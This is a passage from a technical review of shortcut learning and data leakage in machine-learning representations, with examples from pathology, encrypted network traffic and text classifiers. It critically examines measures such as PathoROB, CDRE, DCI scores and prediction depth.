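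Both scores require labels for class and centre. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, propose a measure that needs only the centre labels. They reduce the representations of whole slides to a two-dimensional map and calculate how tightly the slides from each centre cluster, on a scale from 0 (the centres overlap) to 1 (they are fully separate). On 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals, the eight models scored between 0.028 and 0.686. These scores had an absolute correlation of 0.89 with the original robustness index. But a low score only shows that the centres are mixed, as they would also be in a representation with no useful information.

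A classifier can be robust to moderate changes in each image even if the representation is organised mainly by centre. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measured how robust linear classifiers were to noise, blur, compression and stain changes. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the best of the twelve pathology models tested, despite its very low scores for robustness to centres.

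### Fine-tuning against stains and scanners

Two studies from 2026 raised the PathoROB index by training existing models further. In one of them, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) improved all ten models they tried, raising the average index over three datasets from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's average rose from 0.47 to 0.81, and its index on Camelyon alone rose from 0.019 to 0.702.

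They also clustered Phikon-v2's Camelyon representations without using labels and compared the clusters with the real groups. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

| Phikon-v2 | Agreement with centre | Agreement with tumour or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

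None of the five Camelyon centres contributed images to the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, images from the three centres that used the same type of scanner formed a single cloud, while the two centres with other scanners each had their own. The original representation was therefore organised largely by equipment, and the centre label partly identified the scanner.

This reorganisation had little effect on ordinary classification scores. Across 16 tissue classification datasets, the ten models' average k-NN score rose from 80.1 to 80.7, and their average linear-probe score stayed at about 83.3. Phikon-v2 gained 3.7 points with k-NN and 1.4 with a linear probe, but UNI2-h, the best model with a linear probe, lost 0.8. Gains on other tasks were modest. For example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

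Filiot and colleagues work at Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned models, and their paper does not explain the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open alternative called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset in which the same tissue appears with 13 stains and on seven scanners. Given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner, the model has to find the same piece of tissue among 900 patches that all share another combination. Stain and scanner cannot help it choose among them, so it has to use the tissue itself.

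SPECTRA raised the average PathoROB index of each of the seven models tested, by 0.048 (Virchow2) to 0.366 (Phikon-v2). Average k-NN accuracy on the same benchmark changed by only −0.005 to 0.003, so the change in the representation was hardly visible from accuracy alone.

The researchers used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the gains in the index may be somewhat inflated. But the fine-tuned models also did better on tests not used for this choice. One used combinations of stain and scanner that were not in the training data. Given a patch, the models had to find the same tissue, with the same stain but from a different scanner, among 256 candidates. Every fine-tuned model succeeded at least 99.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% to 97.8% before fine-tuning. Predictions of gene activity and classification of whole slides also improved for every model.

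### Removing a confounder and testing for leakage

Fine-tuning with matched images requires several pictures of the same tissue. Other methods use labels for the confounder instead. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of them on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick writing |
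| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) | An artificial image filter |

The confounder matched the label in 95% of the training images. The encoder produced only four numbers per image, two for the task and two for the confounder, and each pair had its own linear head. Without further measures, the task pair can also encode the confounder.

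The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats images with rare combinations of label and confounder until all combinations are about equally common. Adversarial training uses a single shared representation and trains the encoder to make the confounder impossible to predict from it. The remaining methods penalise statistical dependence between the two pairs. One uses distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate how much information the pairs share. A third uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares their distributions.

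Müller and Berens measured AUC on the main task with an inverted test set, where the confounder did not match the label in 95% of images. They also ran a leakage test, in which a k-NN classifier with k = 30 tried to predict the confounder from the part of the representation intended for the task. On a balanced test set, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no trace of the confounder. Each cell below gives the AUC as a percentage, followed by the accuracy on the leakage test.

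| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 / 80% | 46 / 85% | 74 / 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84% | 84 / 67% | 90 / 80% |
| Adversarial training | 96 / 59% | 64 / 69% | 93 / 76% |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64% | 49 / 76% | 88 / 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 / 52% | 85 / 54% | 98 / 55% |
| MINE | 98 / 48% | 85 / 52% | 97 / 53% |
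| MMD and rebalancing | 97 / 98% | 77 / 60% | 93 / 96% |

On the digits and chest X-rays, rebalancing alone came within one point of the best AUC, but much more of the confounder remained in the representation. On the digits, slightly more remained than after ordinary training. Rebalancing removes the reward for using the confounder to predict the label, but it does not penalise the encoder for keeping it. The linear head can learn to give the confounder little weight, as the new heads did in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. A later head trained on unbalanced data could start using the confounder again.

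The ordinary test set was even less informative. Every method, including ordinary training, scored 98% or 99% on the original retinal images, none of which had the artificial filter. On the original chest X-rays, ordinary training had an AUC of 79%, but this fell to 46% when the correlation was reversed.

MMD may have performed poorly because of what it measures. Müller and Berens suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem is that two identical copies of a feature have an MMD of about zero, because their distributions match, even though each copy completely determines the other. The retinal results look a little like this. After training with MMD and rebalancing, the k-NN classifier identified drusen with 85% accuracy from one pair of numbers and 80% from the other, and it detected the filter with 96% accuracy from either pair.

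MINE and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing removed the confounder about equally well, but MINE was much slower, taking 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays compared with three for the combination. The combination often placed the two task numbers along a single line, so its low leakage came with a partly collapsed representation.

The leakage test can only find a confounder that someone has labelled, and images may contain several. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source. Models trained on it relied on position markers, annotations and image borders. A model that can no longer use one of these cues may switch to another.

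## Network traffic and text: accuracy that depends on leaks and surface cues

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each has headers, which hold delivery information such as addresses, and a payload, which holds the content. Encryption hides most of the payload, but network operators still want to know which website or app produced the traffic, for example to manage congestion or find malware. To classify encrypted traffic, researchers have trained encoders on large numbers of unlabelled packets, much as others train language models on text. One of these encoders, ET-BERT, learns partly by predicting bytes masked from its input.

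Studies of such encoders reported accuracies of up to 98%, which was surprising because well-encrypted bytes are practically random and should contain no patterns to learn. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) retested five of the encoders and traced much of their accuracy to how earlier studies had divided the data.

### How splitting by packet leaks the answer

A flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. In a packet split, researchers divide the packets at random between the training and test sets, so packets from the same flow end up in both. In a flow split, they put all the packets of a flow in the same set.

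The choice matters because packets from the same flow carry similar numbers. TCP, a protocol that many web connections use, counts the bytes sent in each direction. Each computer starts its count at a random one of about 4.3 billion possible values. Every packet contains the sender's current count (the sequence number) and the sender's place in the other computer's count (the acknowledgement number). Both numbers usually stay within a narrow range for the whole flow.

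Suppose a dataset has 46,000 flows, and each computer sends 100,000 bytes per flow. A flow's sequence numbers then cover about one in 43,000 of the possible values, so a given number probably also falls within the range of about one unrelated flow. But the sequence and acknowledgement numbers together identify the flow almost perfectly, because the chance that any unrelated flow matches both is only about 1 in 40,000.

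If 80% of packets go into the training set, a test packet from a five-packet flow has a 99.8% chance of sharing that flow with at least one training packet. A classifier could copy the label of the training packet with the closest numbers and nearly always be right without having learned anything about websites. It would fail on new connections, because those start from new random numbers.

A flow split removes this shortcut because no training packet comes from the same connection as a test packet. Zhao and colleagues compared the two splits on CSTNET, a dataset where the task is to identify which of 120 websites a packet belongs to. In the table, "unfrozen" means that the encoder keeps training on the labelled packets along with the head, and "frozen" means that it stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues designed Pcap-Encoder themselves.

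| Encoder | Packet split, unfrozen | Flow split, unfrozen | Flow split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The flow split lowered the accuracy of the five existing encoders to around 40% or less. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because for the flow split the researchers also cut every website's training data to match the website with the least. In a related test on whole flows, ET-BERT did better when they left the training data unbalanced.

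To test the leak more directly, Zhao and colleagues took the ET-BERT classifier from the packet split and randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed these fields from the training packets too, accuracy recovered to 52.2%. That is still well above the 28.0% for the flow split, so the packets probably contained other traces of their flow.

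### What freezing the encoder tests

An unfrozen encoder can change completely during training, so its final accuracy may depend little on what it learned from unlabelled traffic. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced all of ET-BERT's pretrained weights with random ones before training it on the websites. With the packet split, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 97.1%, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing to the original score.

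When the encoder is frozen, only the head learns from the labels, as with the linear probes and retrained heads in earlier sections. The score then depends on what the head can extract from the existing representation. In this test, all five existing encoders scored below 30%.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at the five nearest neighbours of each packet in ET-BERT's representation. For 71% of packets, none of the five came from the same website as the packet. If the neighbours were random and the websites equally common, the figure would be about 96%, so the representation contained some information about the website, but not much.

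After unfrozen training, all five neighbours came from the right website for 97% of packets. This may not show that the representation is well organised, because the encoder had trained with the packet split and many of the neighbours may have been packets from the same connection.

The single-packet test also puts four of the five encoders at a disadvantage, because they process several packets at a time and the researchers gave them copies of one packet instead. On whole flows, even with a flow split, the five encoders scored between 55.3% and 90.8% when unfrozen, but only 16.9% to 46.3% when frozen. The pretrained representations were weak in both tests, but the 40% ceiling applies only to single packets.

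### Simple methods and internet addresses

Pcap-Encoder had by far the best frozen score. Zhao and colleagues had trained it to reconstruct packets and answer questions about their headers, such as what the destination address was. But standard decision-tree methods scored even higher when the researchers gave them hand-picked header fields.

The next table compares them by macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its items that the classifier finds with the share of predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over all classes, so rare websites count as much as common ones.

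| Method (flow split) | With internet addresses | Without internet addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 |

All four methods depended heavily on the addresses of the computers involved. A server's address is a legitimate clue while the website stays on that server, but it can fail when the site moves or shares a server with others. Pcap-Encoder's high frozen score therefore shows that its representation preserves useful header fields, but doesn't show that those fields would identify the same websites on another network. Removing the encrypted payload barely lowered its score, to 63.6.

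### Leaks that a flow split leaves behind

A random flow split can put flows from the same computer in both the training and test sets, so a classifier may still recognise the machine. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, tested this on ISCXVPN, a dataset of ordinary apps used with and without a virtual private network. They kept all flows started by the same computer in one set. YaTC's macro F1 fell from 78.3 with a random flow split to 23.2, and NetMamba's fell from 72.6 to 23.6. On USTC-TFC, a dataset of malware and ordinary apps, both lost about 23 points.

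Accuracy may not fall only because the classifier can no longer recognise the computer. Holding out computers also reduces the variety of traffic in the training set, and a new computer may use the same app differently. But Yu and colleagues also varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test sets. Going from none to all of them raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points, compared with only about 8 points when addresses, ports and other identifiers were masked.

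They also confirmed the packet leak. With one packet per flow, packet and flow splits gave almost the same accuracy, as expected if the leak comes from packets of the same flow appearing in both the training and test sets. With all packets included, the packet split scored 17.8 points higher than the flow split on ISCXVPN.

Flows can be easy to recognise even without addresses. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Measurement Metrics* that, on average, 87% of an ISCXVPN app's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred in no other app in the dataset. A classifier that used only the two ports and the TCP sequence number was 93.3% accurate, close to the 93.6% of a neural network given the first 600 bytes of each packet with addresses masked.

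### Removing a field at test time or before training

Researchers can measure how much a classifier uses a field by removing it from the test data, or by removing it from the training data and retraining the classifier. The two methods often give very different results.

| Classifier and data | Fields removed or masked | Original score | Changed only at test | Changed and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
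| ET-BERT, CSTNET (Zhao and colleagues) | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | 97.4 | 19.5 | 52.2 |
| Neural network, ISCXVPN (Cherepanov and colleagues) | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, ports | 93.6 | 50.2 | 91.1 |
| YaTC, USTC-TFC (Yu and colleagues) | Internet addresses | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET (Yu and colleagues) | Internet addresses | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

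The first two rows give accuracy and the last two give macro F1. Changing a field only at test time shows how sensitive the trained classifier is to it. Yu and colleagues point out that some of the drop may occur because blank addresses did not appear in the training data. Retraining shows whether other information can take the field's place.

In the second row, the original network depended heavily on ports and sequence numbers, but they were not necessary for scoring above 90%. The retrained network may have learned better features or just different shortcuts, and its accuracy does not show which.

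Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for suspicious header fields before training any classifier. They scored each field by its adjusted mutual information with the label, which is about 0 if the field predicts the label no better than chance and 1 if each label has its own single value of the field. They then used knowledge of network protocols to judge whether the highest-scoring fields were legitimate clues.

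Removing the header fields suspected of being shortcuts usually lowered NetMamba's accuracy by only a few points, and sometimes raised it. Blanking addresses and ports lowered its accuracy on ISCXVPN from 88.5% to 83.1%, while blanking sequence and acknowledgement numbers raised its accuracy on USTC-TFC from 98.0% to 98.6%. These results are consistent with the large effects in Zhao and colleagues' packet split, because Wang and colleagues split their data by flow, so sequence numbers could no longer link test packets to training packets.

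The screening can also miss shortcuts because it scores one field at a time. Two header fields could form a shortcut together even if neither predicts the label alone, as in the XOR problem described earlier.

### Better encoders for encrypted traffic

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to Zhao and colleagues' pessimism in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They split the data by flow and masked addresses and ports. The older encoders again did badly on CSTNET when frozen, even with five packets per flow. ET-BERT scored 17.9%, NetMamba 14.4% and YaTC 38.0%.

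Liu and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to a shortcut in pretraining. ET-BERT divides traffic into overlapping pairs of bytes, so the bytes a, b, c and d become (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d). If training hides only the middle pair, the encoder can copy b from the pair before it and c from the pair after it, without learning how different bytes relate to each other.

The payloads also include some unencrypted settings, which the server sends when a connection opens. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the payload of the first packet in each flow, the accuracy of their best classifier fell from 90.4% to 61.1%. Shuffling the payloads of the other four packets lowered it only to 89.0%. The classifier was therefore using the unencrypted part of the traffic, not decoding the encrypted part.

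That classifier uses AlignTraffic, which combines two encoders that learn to predict individual bytes. It also learns to match the two encoders' representations of the same traffic.

| Method, CSTNET flows | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision-tree method | 78.1% | 58.5 |
| AlignTraffic, frozen | 67.1% | 64.2 |
| AlignTraffic, unfrozen | 90.4% | 89.2 |

These results show that pretraining can produce a much more useful representation of encrypted traffic than the older encoders did. But the frozen version beat the decision trees only on macro F1, not on accuracy. The clear advantage came after further training on labelled data, when the unfrozen version led by 6 to 31 points of macro F1 on four tasks.

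AlignTraffic also did well on a more demanding test with private data. Liu and colleagues trained it on traffic from one region and tested it in two Chinese cities without further training. It was 95.8% accurate in Beijing and 87.5% in Xi'an, compared with 94.8% and 81.4% for an existing industrial system.

On single CSTNET packets, however, decision trees scored much higher, with a macro F1 of 63.7 compared with 25.0 for AlignTraffic and 37.2 for the best of the other encoders. Most single packets lack the readable settings from the start of the connection. The result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for the same kind of task.

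### Capital letters, speaker labels and shared words

Text classifiers can depend on equally superficial cues. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on text with three shortcuts:

- **Capitalisation.** In SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lowercase.
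- **Speaker prefix.** In the same dataset, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Word overlap.** In MNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Singh selected training pairs so that a high share of common words usually went with "yes".

Singh varied how many training examples had the shortcut, then tested the models on sentences with and without it. When the share of training sentences with the capitalisation cue rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

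The commonly distributed version of SST-2 is in lowercase, so a model that relied only on capitalisation would call every unaltered sentence positive and be right about half the time. Llama's 49.0% therefore does not mean that it had become unable to judge sentiment. The test without speaker prefixes is less severe, because it removes the cue instead of making it misleading for half the sentences.

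The result also seems to depend on the amount of data. In a later experiment with 10,000 training sentences, 99% of them with the cue, Llama scored 69.6% on unaltered sentences. The earlier experiments apparently used 2,000, so the 1% without the cue grew from 20 sentences to 100, which gives a model more chance to learn from the wording.

### The cosine between task and shortcut probes

Singh proposes a way to detect this kind of problem from the representation. One linear probe learns to predict the task label and another learns to predict the shortcut. If w_c and w_s are their weight vectors, the measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

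CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

The name stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. The measure is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh argues that a high value is a sign of harmful reliance on the shortcut, but that a model can encode the shortcut harmlessly when the value is low.

The reported results only partly support this. The gap in the table is Llama's accuracy with the shortcut minus its accuracy without it, after training with the shortcut in 99% of examples. The last column gives approximate values from Singh's plots of the deeper layers during training.

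| Shortcut | Gap, in points | CDRE during training |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 51 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Speaker prefix | 30 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Word overlap | 15 | 0.10–0.15 |

Capitalisation has both the largest gap and the highest CDRE. But speaker prefixes have twice the gap of word overlap at about the same CDRE. Elsewhere, Singh gives a final CDRE of only 0.0072 for speaker prefixes in the experiment with 10,000 sentences. The gap in that experiment was 14.0 points, almost the same as the 15.0 for word overlap, so a CDRE close to zero did not mean a small gap.

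There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, since CDRE need not reflect whether a classifier uses the irrelevant property. In the earlier example with four items, the class is x₁ and the irrelevant property is x₂. For the representation (x₁, x₂), the two probe directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so CDRE is 0. For the slanted representation (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂), they are (1, −5) and (0, 1), and CDRE is 0.98. Classifiers that use the first direction in each pair ignore x₂ and give identical answers on every test. A head with weights (0, 1) on the first representation would rely entirely on x₂, but CDRE would still be 0.

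Another problem is that the SST-2 probes used only 100 examples, while Llama represents each token as 2,048 numbers. A probe can usually fit any labelling of so few points (see the section on linear heads). Many directions then fit equally well, and the probe's settings determine which one it finds.

A simplified case shows how much CDRE can vary by chance. Suppose the representations of n examples all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Let yᵢ be the task label of example i and sᵢ its shortcut label, each 1 or −1 and equally often either. With a penalty on large weights, each probe's direction is the sum of the representations multiplied by their labels. The cosine between the probes is then

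(1/n) Σ yᵢsᵢ,

which is just the correlation between the two sets of labels. If the labels are unrelated, its average size is about 0.08 for 100 examples and 0.036 for the 500 used with MNLI. Real representations are not perpendicular, so these are only rough guides. Still, they suggest that a value of 0.1 is close to chance on SST-2 but less so on MNLI.

Singh also trained models with a penalty designed to lower CDRE. Accuracy without the shortcut changed as follows:

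| Shortcut | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 69.6% to 79.6% | 61.2% to 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | 86.0% to 85.8% | 88.2% to 88.0% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% to 90.2% | 81.3% to 91.3% |

Four of the six changes are gains of exactly 10.0 points, and the other two are losses of 0.2. With 2,000 test examples, random variation would normally make such figures differ by at least several tenths of a point. Singh does not comment on the pattern, and someone should check it against the raw predictions before relying on the gains.

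The reported results also come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. An appendix lists three more seeds, but it labels their curves "illustrative" and gives no numerical results. CDRE is therefore worth testing further, but it is not an established measure of reliance on shortcuts. A stronger test would use several seeds, many more probe examples and a comparison with probes trained on random labels.

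### Actor names in film reviews

Changing the model itself can give more direct evidence than measuring the angle between two probes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, took this approach with GPT-2, an older language model. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. These names appeared in about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews.

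They then tested each review with its original actor and with each of the two inserted names. The table shows averages over four training runs.

| Test reviews | Original actor | Name linked to positive reviews | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. This effect would hardly show on an ordinary test set, because if the names were as rare there as in training and always appeared with their usual label, they would raise overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

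When the names appeared in 1% of training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with the misleading name. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time still reduced accuracy by about 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied how the name affected the answer by copying the model's internal activations from one version of a review to another. They traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the model's last layers. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and these few responded strongly to the names and pushed the model towards one label.

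Switching off these heads reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6 in the model they examined. Accuracy on reviews with the original actors barely changed, falling by 0.3 points on positive reviews and rising by 0.6 on negative ones. This shortcut was therefore much easier to separate from the task than the one in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion network. But the cue was artificial and the model was small. The fix was also incomplete, since accuracy on negative reviews was still 61.8% with the misleading name, compared with 73.1% with the original actor.

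### Recognising the dataset a prompt came from

A dataset can act as a confounder if its texts have a recognisable style. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers that label language model prompts as malicious or harmless. The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's representations, and the prompts came from 18 public datasets.

The AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 when the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The gap for three other language models ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Holding out a dataset serves the same purpose as holding out a flow or a computer in the traffic studies.

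Another linear classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using the model's raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been about 14% accurate. Several datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets would also reveal the prompt's label.

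This does not prove that the original classifiers used the dataset's identity. Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC changed by only 0.001, and he does not claim that those features caused the gap. Part of the gap may also come from pooling the scores of a different classifier for each held-out dataset, because those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell within single datasets. On one with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

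## Measures that use labels, known factors or the course of training

Researchers who have labelled a possible confounder, such as a scanner or a source dataset, can measure how well a representation separates it from the property that matters. Many such measures come from research on disentanglement, which tries to give each independent property of the data, called a factor, its own coordinate in the representation.

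### Three scores for known factors

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed scores for disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extended these scores and explained the assumptions behind them.

The calculation starts by training a predictor for each factor. R_ij is coordinate i's share of the total contribution to predicting factor j, so the shares for each factor add up to 1. With K factors and L coordinates, the scores are

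D = Σᵢ ρᵢ [1 − H_K(row i of R)]

C = (1/K) Σⱼ [1 − H_L(column j of R)]

I = 1 − the average prediction error.

H is the entropy, with logarithms to base K or L so that its maximum is 1. Each row is first rescaled to add up to 1, and ρᵢ is coordinate i's share of all the contributions. D is 1 if every coordinate helps predict only one factor, and C is 1 if every factor depends on only one coordinate.

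The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, needs no trained predictor. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor zⱼ, MIG takes the two coordinates with the most information about it, c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎, and measures how far apart they are:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [I(c₍₁₎; zⱼ) − I(c₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

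The silhouette score uses distances instead of coordinates. If a is an item's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all items ranges from −1 to 1. Calculating it once with class labels and once with confounder labels shows whether the class or the confounder influences the distances more.

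The table shows all these measures for the four scans from the section on label-free measures, one scan for each combination of disease and scanner. The predictors are linear, and a coordinate's contribution is the size of its weight after all coordinates are scaled to the same variance.

| Representation | D | C | I | MIG | Silhouette, disease | Silhouette, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
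| (3 × disease, scanner) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| (3 × scanner, disease) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.68 |
| (disease + scanner, disease − scanner) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (disease + 5 × scanner, scanner) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| (disease, disease, scanner) | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The first two representations get perfect scores for disentanglement, although the scanner dominates the distances in the second. Only the silhouettes tell them apart.

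The third representation is a rotated and enlarged copy of (disease, scanner). A linear head can still recover both factors perfectly, but D, C and MIG all fall to 0 because neither factor has a coordinate to itself. Judging a representation by these three scores therefore assumes that a good one gives each factor its own coordinate. This helps someone who wants to inspect or edit one coordinate at a time, but a linear head doesn't need it.

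All the measures depend on a list of factors. If the patient's age also affected the first coordinate, a table with only disease and scanner might not show it.

Comparing the two silhouettes also requires a balanced sample. Suppose a representation encodes only the scanner, and the scanner matches the disease in 95% of scans. The silhouette is 1 for the scanner and about 0.85 for the disease, so the representation looks well organised by both. With equal numbers of scans for every combination of scanner and disease status, the disease silhouette falls to 0. A silhouette can also be low when the classes are easy to separate. The class silhouette is only 0.29 for the earlier square with two clumps per class, which k-NN classifies perfectly.

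### How the predictor changes the score

Eastwood and colleagues tested their scores on about a million photographs of a robotic arm, with seven known factors such as the object's colour and the height of the camera. They calculated D with three kinds of predictor. Two of the encoders were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images and reconstruct them. One of them, the β-VAE, has an extra penalty that encourages independent coordinates.

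| Representation | D, neural network | D, random Fourier features | D, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

With a neural network as the predictor, the β-VAE scores as the most disentangled of the four. With a random forest, the raw pixels, which few people would call a well-organised representation, score more than twice as high as the β-VAE. This may be because decision trees can find single pixels that change with only one factor.

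Eastwood and Williams suggested lasso regression or random forests as the predictor for computing D, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used gradient-boosted trees. Published values of D are therefore hard to compare unless they were computed with the same predictor.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy. In its example, a coordinate reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, yet scores only 0.6. With ten factors, a coordinate that gets 70% of its importance from one factor and the rest equally from the other nine has a D of only 0.45.

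Eastwood and colleagues added a score called explicitness, which measures how complicated a predictor must be to use the information. They train predictors of increasing capacity and plot their errors. If the simplest predictor achieves the lowest error, explicitness is 1. The rotated representation in the table above would score 1 with linear predictors, despite its D of 0.

Across 30 encoders, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of new linear heads, while D and C correlated much more weakly. But the researchers made the 14 test tasks from the same seven factors they used to calculate explicitness, so the comparison favoured explicitness. The result may not carry over to tasks that depend on other factors.

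### Prediction depth

Some measures track a prediction across a network's layers instead of examining only the final representation. Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a k-NN classifier to every layer. An input's depth is the first layer whose k-NN prediction matches those of all later layers. If the predictions at five layers are "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat", the depth is 3.

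Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They argued that an irrelevant feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They tested this on stacked images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, with a shortcut in the upper half that always matched the label. After measuring the average prediction depth of each kind of picture separately, they trained a ResNet-18 on the stacked images and tested it with the upper half blanked out.

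| Shortcut (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 100.0% | 50.8% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
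| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 100.0% | 68.8% |

The network ignored the shortcut when it was deeper than the core feature and relied on it when it was shallower. The result for the shallower shortcut varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ordinary accuracy was at least 98.9% in every case.

In another experiment, a white patch marked the class of each Japanese character. The average depth was 1.1 with the patch and 5.3 without it, and the network trained with the patch scored only about 8% on the original characters.

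Murali and colleagues then looked at two networks that had learned to detect COVID-19 and pneumonia from chest X-ray datasets in which most or all of the healthy and diseased images came from different sources. For both networks, a large share of the images had a depth between 1 and 4, which was suspicious because these diagnoses are difficult even for doctors. Heat maps of the fourth layer highlighted areas outside the lungs.

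A third network was trained to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so the tube appears in many positive X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without one, using the same healthy people for comparison. The disease itself may also have been easier to see in one group. Peaks at layers 4 and 40 gave an early warning, appearing after the first pass through the data and hardly changing afterwards.

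An early peak may also mean that the task is easy. The digits have an average depth of only 2.2 even without a shortcut. Prediction depth is therefore most useful when researchers have reason to expect a hard task or have a clean dataset for comparison.

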